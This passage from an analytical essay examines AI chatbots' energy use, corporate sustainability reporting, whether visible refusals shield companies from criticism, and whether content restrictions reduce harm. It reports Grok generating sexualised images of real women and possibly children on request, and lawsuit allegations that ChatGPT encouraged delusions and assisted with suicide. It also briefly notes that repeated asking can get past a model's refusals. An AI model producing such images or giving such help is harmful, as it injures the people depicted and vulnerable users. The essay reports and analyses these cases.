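Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 estimates from 13 sources, recorded what each one included, and adjusted them to cover the same equipment. Five estimates for ordinary chat on ChatGPT, Gemini or a similar large service fell between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Separate research groups calculated three of the five, so the range doesn't depend entirely on what Google and OpenAI chose to disclose. About a third of a watt-hour now seems a reasonable figure for a short chat answer.

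### From one prompt to a year

OpenAI reported in December 2024 that ChatGPT was handling a billion messages a day. At Altman's 0.34 Wh each, a year's worth would need:

- 0.34 Wh × 1 billion messages = 340 megawatt-hours a day
- 340 megawatt-hours × 365 days = 124,100 megawatt-hours, or about 0.12 terawatt-hours (TWh), a year

The world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's update *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. ChatGPT's messages would make up about 0.026% of this. The message count is two years old and ChatGPT has many more users now, but even ten times as many messages would make up about 0.26%.

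Google's figure excludes training, and Altman's may too. Luccioni and colleagues list 3,500 megawatt-hours for training Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which is less than 3% of the yearly total above. Training the largest closed models may have taken far more energy, but their developers don't disclose how much.

The data-centre total includes email, video streaming, business software and everything else that runs on servers. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* puts world electricity consumption in 2025 at 28,600 TWh, and data centres used about 1.7% of that. Their consumption grew by 17% that year, while consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of global demand, with the AI-focused part tripling.

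AI's energy demand is growing fast even though each prompt uses little energy. The IEA says that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, and that the main AI providers reported three times as many active users as a year earlier. If those users had all kept asking the same simple questions, the electricity needed to answer them would have dropped. But people have moved on to video, long reasoning and software that works by itself, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request. Companies have also been building data centres to train larger models.

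When Google published its figure, it compared the energy used by a median prompt with less than nine seconds of television. The technology news site The Decoder called the comparison "classic PR" that shifted attention from the billions of prompts people send. The sums above suggest that billions of short text prompts don't use very much energy in total. The better objection is that short text prompts no longer represent how AI companies use electricity.

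### Why an old median misleads

Google based its unusual median on the average energy per prompt for each model behind the Gemini app. It ranked the models from lowest to highest, went up the list until it had covered half of all prompts, and reported the average for the model it had reached. Elsworth and colleagues preferred a median because a few prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy and would distort an average. A median makes sense for describing a typical prompt, but a company's electricity bill also includes the exceptional ones.

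Reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, account for some of the exceptions. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that extended reasoning produced 21% to 75% more text per problem, while the energy for each token, or fragment of a word, changed by less than 1%. Energy use therefore rises roughly in proportion to the length of the workings. Bahi estimates that a reasoning answer uses 4.7 Wh (range 1.1 to 34), about 14 times as much as a short chat answer. Nine of the ten estimates behind this figure come from one modelling study, so they could share the same mistake.

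Agents use much more energy than chats. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by editing a program, running it and reading the errors. At each step, the model has to take in what has happened so far. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites data from the coding agent GitHub Copilot, in which the median request contained 68,000 tokens, compared with about 1,000 in a chat. The system had already processed about 63,000 of those tokens at earlier steps and stored the results. Agents would use far more energy if they couldn't reuse this stored work.

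Bahi estimates that one task given to a coding agent uses 150 Wh, about 440 times as much as a short chat answer. The evidence is thin because it comes from two people's logs of their own work and depends on a guess about how much energy a model needs to reread stored text, a figure no company discloses. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review of the research, calls agents' energy use largely unexplored. In laboratory tests reported in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, an agent working through tasks one at a time used 63 times as much energy per output token as a server kept full of requests, partly because the chips sat idle while the agent ran other programs.

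Suppose people send a service 100 requests in a day: 90 short questions, nine that need reasoning and one task for an agent. On Bahi's figures, the median request uses 0.34 Wh but the average is about 2.2 Wh, so multiplying the median by 100 would miss about 85% of the electricity. The service could also double its agent work without changing the median.

If a billion people each gave an agent one task a day, the tasks would use about 55 TWh a year, or 11% of what all data centres used in 2025. This isn't a forecast, since few people use agents this way yet and efficiency will improve. But Google's median dates from May 2025, before agents became common. Google's sustainability page, *Innovating across our operations and supply chain*, still cited it in 2026, with a note that the figure may change as models and users' habits do.

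Better disclosure would let customers consider energy use when choosing a model. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared downloadable models that solved more than 80% of the problems in a mathematics competition. The chips used from 1.5 to 50 Wh per correct answer, depending on the model and hardware. A business choosing between closed models can compare their prices but usually not their energy use.

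### Efficiency, clean power and rising totals

Companies have done a lot to reduce the energy each task needs. Google reports that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Improvements to the models account for a factor of 23, and keeping machines busier accounts for another factor of 1.4. These savings benefit the atmosphere, but they also cut Google's costs, so they are weak evidence of its concern for the environment.

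Emissions and water use have continued to rise at Google and Microsoft. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's greenhouse gas emissions grew by 18% in 2025, the largest annual increase it has disclosed. Its water consumption rose by 34% to 10.9 billion gallons, more than twice as much as in 2021. Microsoft's electricity use grew by 24% to 37 TWh in the year to June 2025 and its water consumption by 22%, according to its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). Microsoft says its emissions rose by 25%. Amazon's and Google's emissions also rose by double digits, but by less, according to Trellis' *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap*.

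Both companies buy a great deal of clean power. In 2025 Google signed contracts for more than 12 gigawatts. *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, by Google's chief sustainability officer (Brandt, 2026), compares this with the electricity needs of Greece. It reports that emissions from Google's own operations fell by 2%, while emissions from its supply chain, including those from making chips and servers, rose by 25%. Google also says that it matched all the electricity it used with renewable purchases. The matching is done over a whole year, so a data centre that runs on gas power at night can still count as fully renewable if Google buys enough solar power elsewhere. According to Axios, the carbon-free share of Google's electricity stayed roughly flat.

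Microsoft's reported emissions depend heavily on the accounting method. The company used to buy "unbundled" certificates, which let a company claim the output of an existing wind or solar farm without buying its electricity. S&P Global (2026) noted that critics have long called this greenwashing because the farm would have produced the power anyway. Microsoft paused these purchases, and its market-based emissions from electricity jumped from 0.26 to 2.7 million tonnes. Measured by the grids it draws on, these emissions were far higher in both years but rose much less steeply, from 10 to 12 million tonnes.

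Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) acknowledges that the pause in buying certificates increased the company's reported emissions, and states that the company would rather spend the money on adding new power to the grid. A company that cared only about its image would have kept buying the certificates. The report also states that Microsoft matched 100% of its electricity with renewable energy, but that total includes renewable power that was already in the local grid. Microsoft's own contracts and generation covered 93%. Luccioni and colleagues want the law to require companies to report emissions by location, which would make such claims easier to judge.

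Water is harder to offset, because restoring a wetland in one river basin doesn't refill a reservoir in another. Microsoft says it replenished more water than it withdrew, but 48% of the water it consumed came from areas under water stress. It accepts that a global balance isn't enough and says it now focuses on the places where it operates. Google replenished about 78% of the fresh water it consumed, and has said new data centres in the most stressed areas will normally use air cooling.

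Google also takes credit for emissions that its products help other people avoid. It estimates these at 41 million tonnes in 2025, about three times its own emissions under its narrower definition. The nine products include Nest thermostats, Waymo's cars and fuel-saving routes in Google Maps, so the estimate is little evidence about chatbots. Luccioni and colleagues are sceptical of such claims. They looked into the popular claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10% and traced it to a Boston Consulting Group report that showed no detailed calculation. They found the same figure in a later report that Google had commissioned. If anything distracts from Google's rising electricity use, its claims about thermostats and route maps are a more obvious candidate than its chatbots' refusals.

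### Who pays for the electricity

A data centre can raise its neighbours' electricity bills even if it runs entirely on clean power. When supply is tight, a large new customer may force a utility to build power stations and lines, and the utility may spread the cost over all its customers. The IEA points out that bills can fall where there is power to spare, because the new customer helps to pay for existing equipment. Data centres carry a particular risk that the utility will build for demand that never comes, because they go up faster than power lines and their owners often reserve more capacity than they use at first.

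Several companies made promises about electricity costs in 2026. Brandt says that Google structures its energy deals to cover all the costs of the power it uses. Microsoft said in its January plan, Community-First AI Infrastructure, that it would ask regulators to set its rates high enough to cover what its data centres cost the grid. Anthropic's February pledge was broader as written, because it covered price increases caused by its demand as well as new grid connections.

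A company can pay for all the power it uses while its demand still raises the market price for everyone else. To tell whether the company had kept a promise to cover that increase, outsiders would need to know how much electricity a data centre uses and when. Anthropic's pledge would be easier to believe if the company also published its electricity use. The IEA adds that policymakers ultimately decide how to divide the costs of the grid, so local tariffs limit what a company can do voluntarily.

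### What the law requires

Some governments have begun to make companies pay for the electrical equipment they need or disclose their emissions. Oregon passed a law in 2025 that puts very large electricity users, such as data centres, in a separate customer class so that households don't pay for the equipment that serves those users. California's SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report emissions from their operations and electricity starting in 2026, and from their supply chains starting in 2027. They don't have to report how much of the total comes from AI.

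The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the energy their models consume, The Decoder reported in 2025. Developers must give regulators this documentation on request, but they don't have to publish it, and they can use estimates. A separate EU rule requires operators of all but small data centres to report their energy and water use to a European database every year, but the reports don't separate AI from other computing.

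Chatbot users therefore gain little directly from these rules, which may let a regulator in Brussels find out how much energy went into a model but don't let paying customers do the same.

### Does energy belong under "safety"?

Companies have a reasonable case for keeping energy out of their safety publications. Safety work mostly deals with what a model might do or help someone do, whereas a data centre's electricity use does not depend on whether the model's output is harmful. Video streaming uses electricity too, and people do not expect streaming companies to discuss it as a safety issue. Environmental regulators also know far more about power stations than chatbot testers do.

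The boundary isn't that clear, however, because generating electricity can damage people's health. Luccioni and colleagues cite an estimate that training a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 can cause as much air pollution as 10,000 return car trips between Los Angeles and New York. The AI Act lists environmental protection among its aims, beside health and safety. It also mentions energy in its criteria for "systemic risk", but as one way to estimate how much computing went into a model, and so how capable the model may be.

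The complaint doesn't depend on the definition, because it is about companies that want to look responsible, and almost any view of responsibility includes energy use. Whether the public can find the information matters more. If sustainability reports are the proper place for it, they should show how much of a company's energy and water goes to AI.

The reports do well in other respects. Axios observes that reports technology companies once used to boast about clean energy have become a check on their ambitions. Microsoft hired the accountants Deloitte to review its main environmental figures for the latest year, which is more outside checking than most claims about refusals receive. In its latest report, Microsoft also began to give the electricity and water use of its data centres by metropolitan area, so towns can learn something about the data centres near them. Deloitte didn't review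 those figures.

But the reports do much less to separate AI from other computing. Microsoft's data tables break down its electricity use by region and location, but none lists AI separately. Brandt says the growth of AI has made Google's climate goals harder to reach, but gives electricity and emissions figures only for the whole company. Google's median energy per prompt isn't enough to calculate the total energy its prompts use, which would require the number of prompts and their average energy.

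The gap is wider for companies that rent their computers. Microsoft has supplied much of the computing power for ChatGPT, and it counts the electricity for that work in its 37 TWh total, along with the electricity for Xbox, Outlook and all its other cloud customers. ChatGPT could account for a large or fairly small share of that total, and neither company has published a figure that would show which.

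## Does a visible safety measure shield a company from other criticism?

According to the complaint's third claim, visible content restrictions make it easier to overlook gaps such as the missing figure for ChatGPT's electricity use.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that directly tests whether a visible safety measure shields an AI company from other criticism. In such an experiment, researchers would give some people a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests and give others the same chatbot without the refusals. They would then tell everyone that the company keeps some chats for five years, or that it won't disclose its energy use, and compare how harshly the two groups judged the company. The available evidence comes from other industries and from AI studies that each test part of the claim.

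A safety measure could protect a company from criticism or weaken its conduct elsewhere in at least four ways, and each would leave different evidence.

| Mechanism | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Selective disclosure | A company publishes good news and stays silent about the rest, and people don't hold the silence against it | People think better of silent companies than those companies' records justify |
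| Halo effect | People who admire one thing about a company think better of everything else it does | People judge the same lapse more leniently after seeing the safety measure |
| Moral licensing | Staff who feel they have done good allow themselves lapses elsewhere | Conduct on other issues gets worse after a company adopts the measure, but not at similar companies without it |
| Decoupling | A company adopts a formal policy that satisfies outsiders, while daily practice carries on as before | Internal records show staff ignoring the policy, or lacking the money or authority to apply it |

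Selective disclosure and the halo effect affect people outside the company, so they bear directly on the third claim. Moral licensing and decoupling happen inside the company and would help explain why a company neglects data or energy.

### What people make of silence

Imagine 100 companies, half of which are clean on some issue, such as how they treat users' data. Clean companies publish their record 60% of the time, and the others never do. That makes 30 clean companies that publish, 20 clean companies that keep quiet, and 50 others that also keep quiet. A careful observer who comes across a silent company should put the chance that it is clean at 20 in 70:

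(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 29%

Someone who ignores the company's silence stays at 50%, which is 21 percentage points higher than someone who takes it into account. That extra credit is the shield, and the company gets it only from people who never ask why it published nothing.

Real people do seem to make this mistake. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), pairs of people played a game in which one player had private information and chose whether to show it to the other. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the others weren't suspicious enough when they were shown nothing, unless they had repeated feedback. Chatbot users get almost no such feedback, since they rarely find out what a company left unpublished.

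The size of the shield depends on how often clean companies publish. If only 10% of them did, 45 clean companies and 50 others would be silent, and a careful observer would put the chance that a silent company is clean at 47%, so ignoring the silence would hardly matter. Energy is closer to this case. Most companies in the transparency index disclosed nothing about it, so an observer can learn little from one company's silence about how it differs from the rest. A company that published no usage policy, by contrast, would stand out. Laws that make disclosure normal therefore make silence more informative.

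The example involves no safety measure, and a company can benefit from unsuspicious observers whether or not its chatbot refuses anything. Refusals would add to this protection only if they made people less curious about the company's silence on data or made them trust the company more to begin with. Suppose seeing a chatbot refuse to help with a bomb raises someone's starting estimate from 50% to 70%. She ends at 48% if she takes the silence into account and stays at 70% if she ignores it.

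Thinking better of a company because of a visible safety measure isn't necessarily a mistake, since a company that takes care over one risk may well take care over others. But in the transparency index, Anthropic's and OpenAI's openness about their rules was a poor guide to their openness about computing power.

### Lower fines and a forgiven oil company

Some of the best evidence that credit on one issue can protect a company on another comes from bribery cases. *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong, Kubik and colleagues, 2019) studied 131 cases from 1989 to 2016 in which American companies faced penalties for bribing foreign officials. It compared the penalties with a commercial score for corporate responsibility, based on about 60 indicators, including charitable giving, employee relations and environmental record. After allowing for the revenue each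 company earned from its bribes, it found that a company one point higher on the standardised score paid about 30% less, a saving of $6.6 million on the average penalty of $22 million.

Responsible companies may receive lower penalties because their bribes are less outrageous in ways that the case files don't record. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for something that raises a company's score without affecting how its foreign subsidiaries behave. They chose the length of the legal code in the state where the company has its headquarters, adjusted for population. Companies in states with longer codes have higher scores, and their bribes were no smaller. Using only the variation in scores linked to code length, Hong and colleagues estimated that a one-point increase in score cuts penalties by 65%, or $14.3 million.

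Both percentages are too high because Hong and colleagues read coefficients of −0.30 and −0.65 directly as percentages, although the calculation uses the logarithm of the penalty. Converted exactly, the coefficients are reductions of about 26% and 48%. The paper's alternative calculations give 22% without the legal codes and 36% with them. The method also has a weakness, because states with long legal codes have higher earnings and are less often in the South. Hong and colleagues still found the effect after allowing for these differences, though less precisely.

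A halo effect is one explanation for the lower penalties. Juries may think better of a company that gives to charity, and prosecutors who expect this have a reason to settle for less. Prosecutors may also give such a company the benefit of the doubt, or find it easier to deal with. Nearly all the cases ended in a settlement, so the data can't separate these explanations. *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong and Liskovich, 2015), an earlier version of the research, favoured the halo effect and put the saving at $2 million. Because that is so far from $14.3 million, there is more reason to trust the direction of the result than its size.

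Advertising can protect a company too. Between 2000 and 2008, the oil company BP ran a campaign under the slogan "Beyond Petroleum", with a new green and yellow sun as its logo. By the end, a third of people in one survey saw BP as a green brand. In April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and released more than 200 million gallons of oil. *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship* (Barrage, Chyn and Hastings, 2014) compared prices at BP's American petrol stations with those at other stations before and after the spill. In the first month BP's prices fell by 2.9 cents a gallon relative to the others, which could be as much as 18% of the usual retail margin. The average fall was 1.1 cents over the five months before officials declared the well dead.

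Prices fell less where BP had advertised more. BP might have advertised most where drivers were already loyal, so Barrage and colleagues looked at differences in advertising caused by the number of local elections during the campaign years, since political advertisements crowd out commercial ones. They estimated that an extra $3.6 million of advertising in a local television market reduced the fall by 1.44 cents, enough to cancel the average loss. The protection was stronger in places with more hybrid cars and more support for environmental groups, even though one might have expected people there to feel the most betrayed.

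The advertising had no detectable effect on how much fuel BP sold to drivers with company fuel cards, the only sales the researchers could see. BP's protection was also limited to one issue, since green advertising softened the response to an environmental disaster. The closest parallel in AI would be a company whose reputation for safe chatbots helps it after its chatbot does something dangerous. For the complaint to hold, restrictions on weapons and malware would have to reduce criticism about chat logs and electricity. The bribery cases are closer to that, but they concern prosecutors and a broad score covering many costly activities, and a chatbot filter is a much narrower achievement.

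### Do refusals earn any credit?

A visible safety measure can shield a company from other criticism only if people admire the measure, and people whose requests a chatbot refuses mostly don't. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people each rated eight replies to requests that could be innocent or malicious. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes might play a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or someone who wants to offend people. The replies included flat refusals, refusals with a reason or an alternative, vague partial answers and full answers.

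Participants liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone with bad intentions. Flat refusals drew the worst reactions. Partial answers, which gave general information with no indication that anything was missing, cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals.

These results fit Yitz's view that refusals hurt a company's reputation. They also suggest that a company trying to please its users would make restrictions hard to notice, whereas one using them as a shield would want people to see them. However, participants acted out motives the researchers had assigned, and they rated replies but were not asked about the company's wider conduct.

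Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested whether a chatbot that sometimes declines to answer seems more careful, so that people trust its other answers more. They showed 599 Americans 18 questions with replies from an AI system. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the replies were refusals, and the rest were a mix of correct answers and plausible false ones. People rated the system's answers as no more accurate when it refused some questions than when it refused none.

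Participants even preferred false answers to refusals, although they could tell that the false ones were less accurate. Their average satisfaction with an unexplained refusal was about 1.2 on a five-point scale. Giving a reason raised it to 1.9 when refusals were rare but made no significant difference when they were frequent. The reason was always that the system lacked information or had found conflicting information. In El Touny's terms, the model could not answer, so these refusals weren't content restrictions. People might think better of a refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent. The study also removed all company logos, so it tested whether caution improves the reputation of a chatbot's answers, not the reputation of the company that made it.

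Like refusals, warning labels are a visible safety measure. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested them on a flattering chatbot. It measured how much participants trusted the chatbot, how objective they found it, whether they would use it again, how right they felt in a dispute and how willing they were to make amends. As the title indicates, the labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not its influence on them. A company could therefore cite such a label as evidence of responsibility while the chatbot's flattery still influenced users. The study didn't test whether the label would make people more forgiving about the company's data practices.

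Users may also be the wrong audience to study. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child, a bank buying one for its staff or a senator questioning a chief executive might credit a company for a refusal that would annoy them in their own work. In the bribery cases, the audience was prosecutors. Experiments on these groups would test the third claim better than another survey of disappointed users.

### Do stories about catastrophe distract people?

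A better-tested version of the distraction argument concerns existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Critics have long said that talk of extinction helps technology companies by drawing attention away from bias, misinformation and other present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and partly in Britain.

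Three groups of participants each read five headlines with opening paragraphs, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms and the third about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. Hoes and Gilardi had registered their hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

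The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. People in all groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and worried most about ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses.

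One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so they adjusted for the chance that some results would look significant by luck. After the adjustment, this result just missed the usual threshold (P = 0.051). It didn't reappear in the third and largest experiment, where the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and well within the range of chance.

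This is good evidence that reading about one AI risk doesn't make people stop worrying about another. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and says that readers should generally assume that claims of distraction are false. That seems too strong, because participants rated each risk on its own scale and could give high marks to all of them. Newspapers have limited pages and legislatures have limited sitting days, so either could focus on extinction and neglect privacy even if everyone worried about both.

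The experiments tested news stories, but the complaint is about refusals and other restrictions. A refusal suggests that someone has a danger under control, which could make people less vigilant in a way that an alarming headline about extinction doesn't. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't ask what participants thought of any company, so the results can't show whether a company gains by talking about catastrophe.

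Stories about extinction may not hold enough attention to distract people much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth. They also say that concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. Relationships and mental health are close to what critics mean by manipulation.

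### Where attention has gone

Polls show public concern about data privacy and AI's effect on the environment, which suggests that content restrictions don't hide these issues well. In *How Americans View Data Privacy* (2023), the Pew Research Center reported that 81% of Americans who had heard of AI expected companies' use of it to lead to personal information being used in ways people wouldn't be comfortable with, and 70% had little or no trust in companies to use AI responsibly in their products. In a September 2025 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about four in ten American adults were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment. Fewer were as concerned about the environmental effects of meat production or air travel.

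Legislators and regulators have also taken up these subjects. SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that California passed in October 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. Operators must also remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, to take a break. The reminder addresses prolonged use, which refusals do little to limit. A month earlier, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots, how they make money from users' engagement and what they do with the information people share in conversations.

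Neighbours have opposed data centres. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted $64 billion worth of American projects blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Oregon's law on large electricity users followed later in 2025.

None of this rules out a shield, because attention might have come sooner or been greater without the restrictions, and nobody can observe what would have happened. Legislators took up children's use of chatbots after parents spoke publicly about their children's deaths. They took up data centres where residents could see the buildings and feared higher bills. Default training on users' chats affects far more people than either, but it has not been linked to a child's death or higher bills, and American law still allows it. People seem to notice harms that are close and easy to picture, which would explain the uneven attention even if the restrictions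 played no part.

Journalists haven't waited for companies to raise these subjects either. They wrote about ChatGPT's energy use before OpenAI published a figure, though the company's silence made their coverage less accurate. Secrecy probably did protect OpenAI from criticism over the contractors who read users' chats, at least until documents leaked, but it would have done so regardless of ChatGPT's content restrictions.

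### Licence and decoupling inside companies

A safety measure might also change how a company's staff behave. Moral licensing is the tendency to feel that a good deed has earned one some leeway. List and Momeni tested this in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* by employing more than 1,500 workers and introducing corporate social responsibility for some of them. The number of workers who shirked their main duties rose by 24%. The differences between versions of the experiment were consistent with moral licensing.

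The experiment was large and involved real work and real pay, but its setting differs from an AI company. The workers cheated their employer, whereas the complaint about AI companies is that employees serve their employer at the expense of users or the environment. The workers also weren't managers deciding how long to keep data. A researcher could look for licensing at an AI company by checking whether product teams became less careful about privacy after a major safety launch, but only the companies have the records for that.

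Decoupling is easier for outsiders to look for, because formal policies are usually public. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, gives the extreme case of an ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it. Most large AI companies do more than that, but they don't always do what they promised. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments the Biden administration negotiated with them. The best company scored 83.3% and the worst 13.3%.

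Companies scored much higher on things that are easy to publish than on things that take more effort. At least 14 of the 16 companies reported which uses of their models were inappropriate, but only five got credit for reporting safety evaluations, and no more than three for empowering their trust and safety teams. Decoupling would produce this pattern. But the researchers had to judge from public information, so a company with a powerful safety team that it never wrote about would also have scored zero.

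OpenAI's research on emotional reliance may be an example from inside a company. OpenAI had left this research out of its release process before the flattering GPT-4o update, but an outsider who knew about the research might reasonably have assumed that it influenced releases.

### When safety claims backfire

Public promises also give outsiders something to measure a company against. The White House commitments could be scored only because the companies had made them. Such promises can become expensive in court, since American consumer-protection law lets governments act against companies that mislead their customers. If a company advertises its product as safe, an attorney general can compare that claim with what the product does.

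Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida had done so in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, by Tech Policy Press, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

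The suits cover both failures of content restrictions, such as help with violence, and conduct that critics call manipulation, such as reinforcing a delusion. OpenAI's reputation for safety let the states make the same argument about both, that the company promised safety and didn't deliver it.

Customers may be more forgiving of exaggerated claims than attorneys general are. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, told 401 Americans about an invented health insurer whose cover turned out to be worse than they had hoped. In some versions, the insurer also lied about its use of AI. People felt betrayed and judged it more harshly if it had used AI while denying it. They minded much less if it had falsely claimed to use AI, and rated it about the same as an honest insurer. If safety claims work the same way, a company would lose little goodwill by exaggerating its safeguards and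 much more by hiding something customers care about, such as who reads their chats. But boasting about technology is common in advertising, and a parent who relied on a false promise of safety might react very differently.

Anthropic has built much of its reputation on safety, but this did not stop the FTC from asking about privacy when it investigated safety incidents at the company. The agency confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer-protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

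Safeguards could still reduce what a company pays if it loses a case. Prosecutors in the bribery cases pursued companies with good reputations but settled with them for less, and the states might do the same with OpenAI. The company already cites its safeguards in its defence in the case over Adam Raine's death.

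## Do content restrictions reduce harm?

Defenders of content restrictions judge them by their results. If a chatbot refuses to make a fake nude from a woman's photograph, she is better off even if the company adopted the rule only to please advertisers. A restriction can also help without stopping everyone. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and some misuse is impulsive, so even a modest obstacle could protect many people.

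The number of harms that a restriction averts is roughly:

harmful attempts × share refused × share of refused users who find no substitute × chance that the help would have led to harm

A substitute is the same help from somewhere else, such as another model or a search engine. The cost of over-refusal then has to come off the total. With invented numbers, suppose a filter faces 1,000 harmful attempts and refuses 90% of them, and each attempt would have had a 5% chance of leading to harm:

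- If 40% of refused users find no substitute, the filter averts 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 18 harms.
- If only 5% find no substitute, it averts 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.25 harms.

If the same filter also blocks 5,000 harmless requests, it blocks about 280 of them for each harm averted in the first case and more than 2,200 in the second. Either ratio might be acceptable for preventing a pandemic, but not for preventing a crude poem.

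The 5% is an average over very different people. Suppose 900 of the attempts come from casual users with a 2% chance of causing harm, and 100 come from determined users with a 32% chance. The average is still 5%. But if every determined user finds a substitute, the 360 people the filter stops are all casual users, and it prevents about seven harms instead of 18.

Safety tests mostly measure the share of harmful requests a model refuses, which is only part of whether restrictions reduce harm and can itself mislead. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, criticised tests that counted an attack as successful whenever the model failed to refuse, even if its answer was useless. A refusal rate can also make a model look safer than it is. If a model refuses 95% of the time and each try is independent, someone who asks ten times has about a 40% chance of getting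 an answer.

### Sexual images of real people

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which has an account on the social network X. At the end of 2025, anyone on X could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European campaign group AI Forensics, found that 95% of the posts addressing Grok were replies to other people's posts. Simple requests worked, so users did not have to trick the system.

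Image requests to Grok surged after December 31, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The *New York Times* article gave two estimates of how many were sexual, one from the newspaper and one from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. AI Forensics had separately examined images from the last week of December.

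| | *New York Times* | Center for Countering Digital Hate | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Dates of those images | January 1–7 | December 29 – January 8 | December 25 – January 1 |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children | People in minimal attire |
| Share | At least 41% | About 65% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | Just over 3 million | None given |

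The Center's figure is higher partly because its definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear. It found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated more than 23,000 overall. These figures don't measure the number of victims, because some people asked for pictures of themselves and one woman might appear in dozens of images. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the Center cautioned that it had not examined the original photographs or the prompts, or established who had consented. Still, even if nine in ten of the *Times*' images were harmless, 180,000 would remain.

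#### What changed after the restrictions

X restricted image generation to paying users on January 8 or 9. In the following week, it announced that nobody could use Grok's X account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by January 13–14.

The paywall must have reduced the number of images, because verified users had made only 22% of them before. If those users had continued at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, the total would have dropped by 78%. The paywall wouldn't explain why the *share* of revealing images also fell, unless paying users wanted different pictures. A change to what Grok would generate is more likely, and AI Forensics also took the drop as a sign of new safeguards.

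The restrictions left obvious gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. X's new rules didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where xAI had offered a "Spicy Mode" for adult content since August 2025. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It reported some of the images to French regulators because the people in them might have been children.

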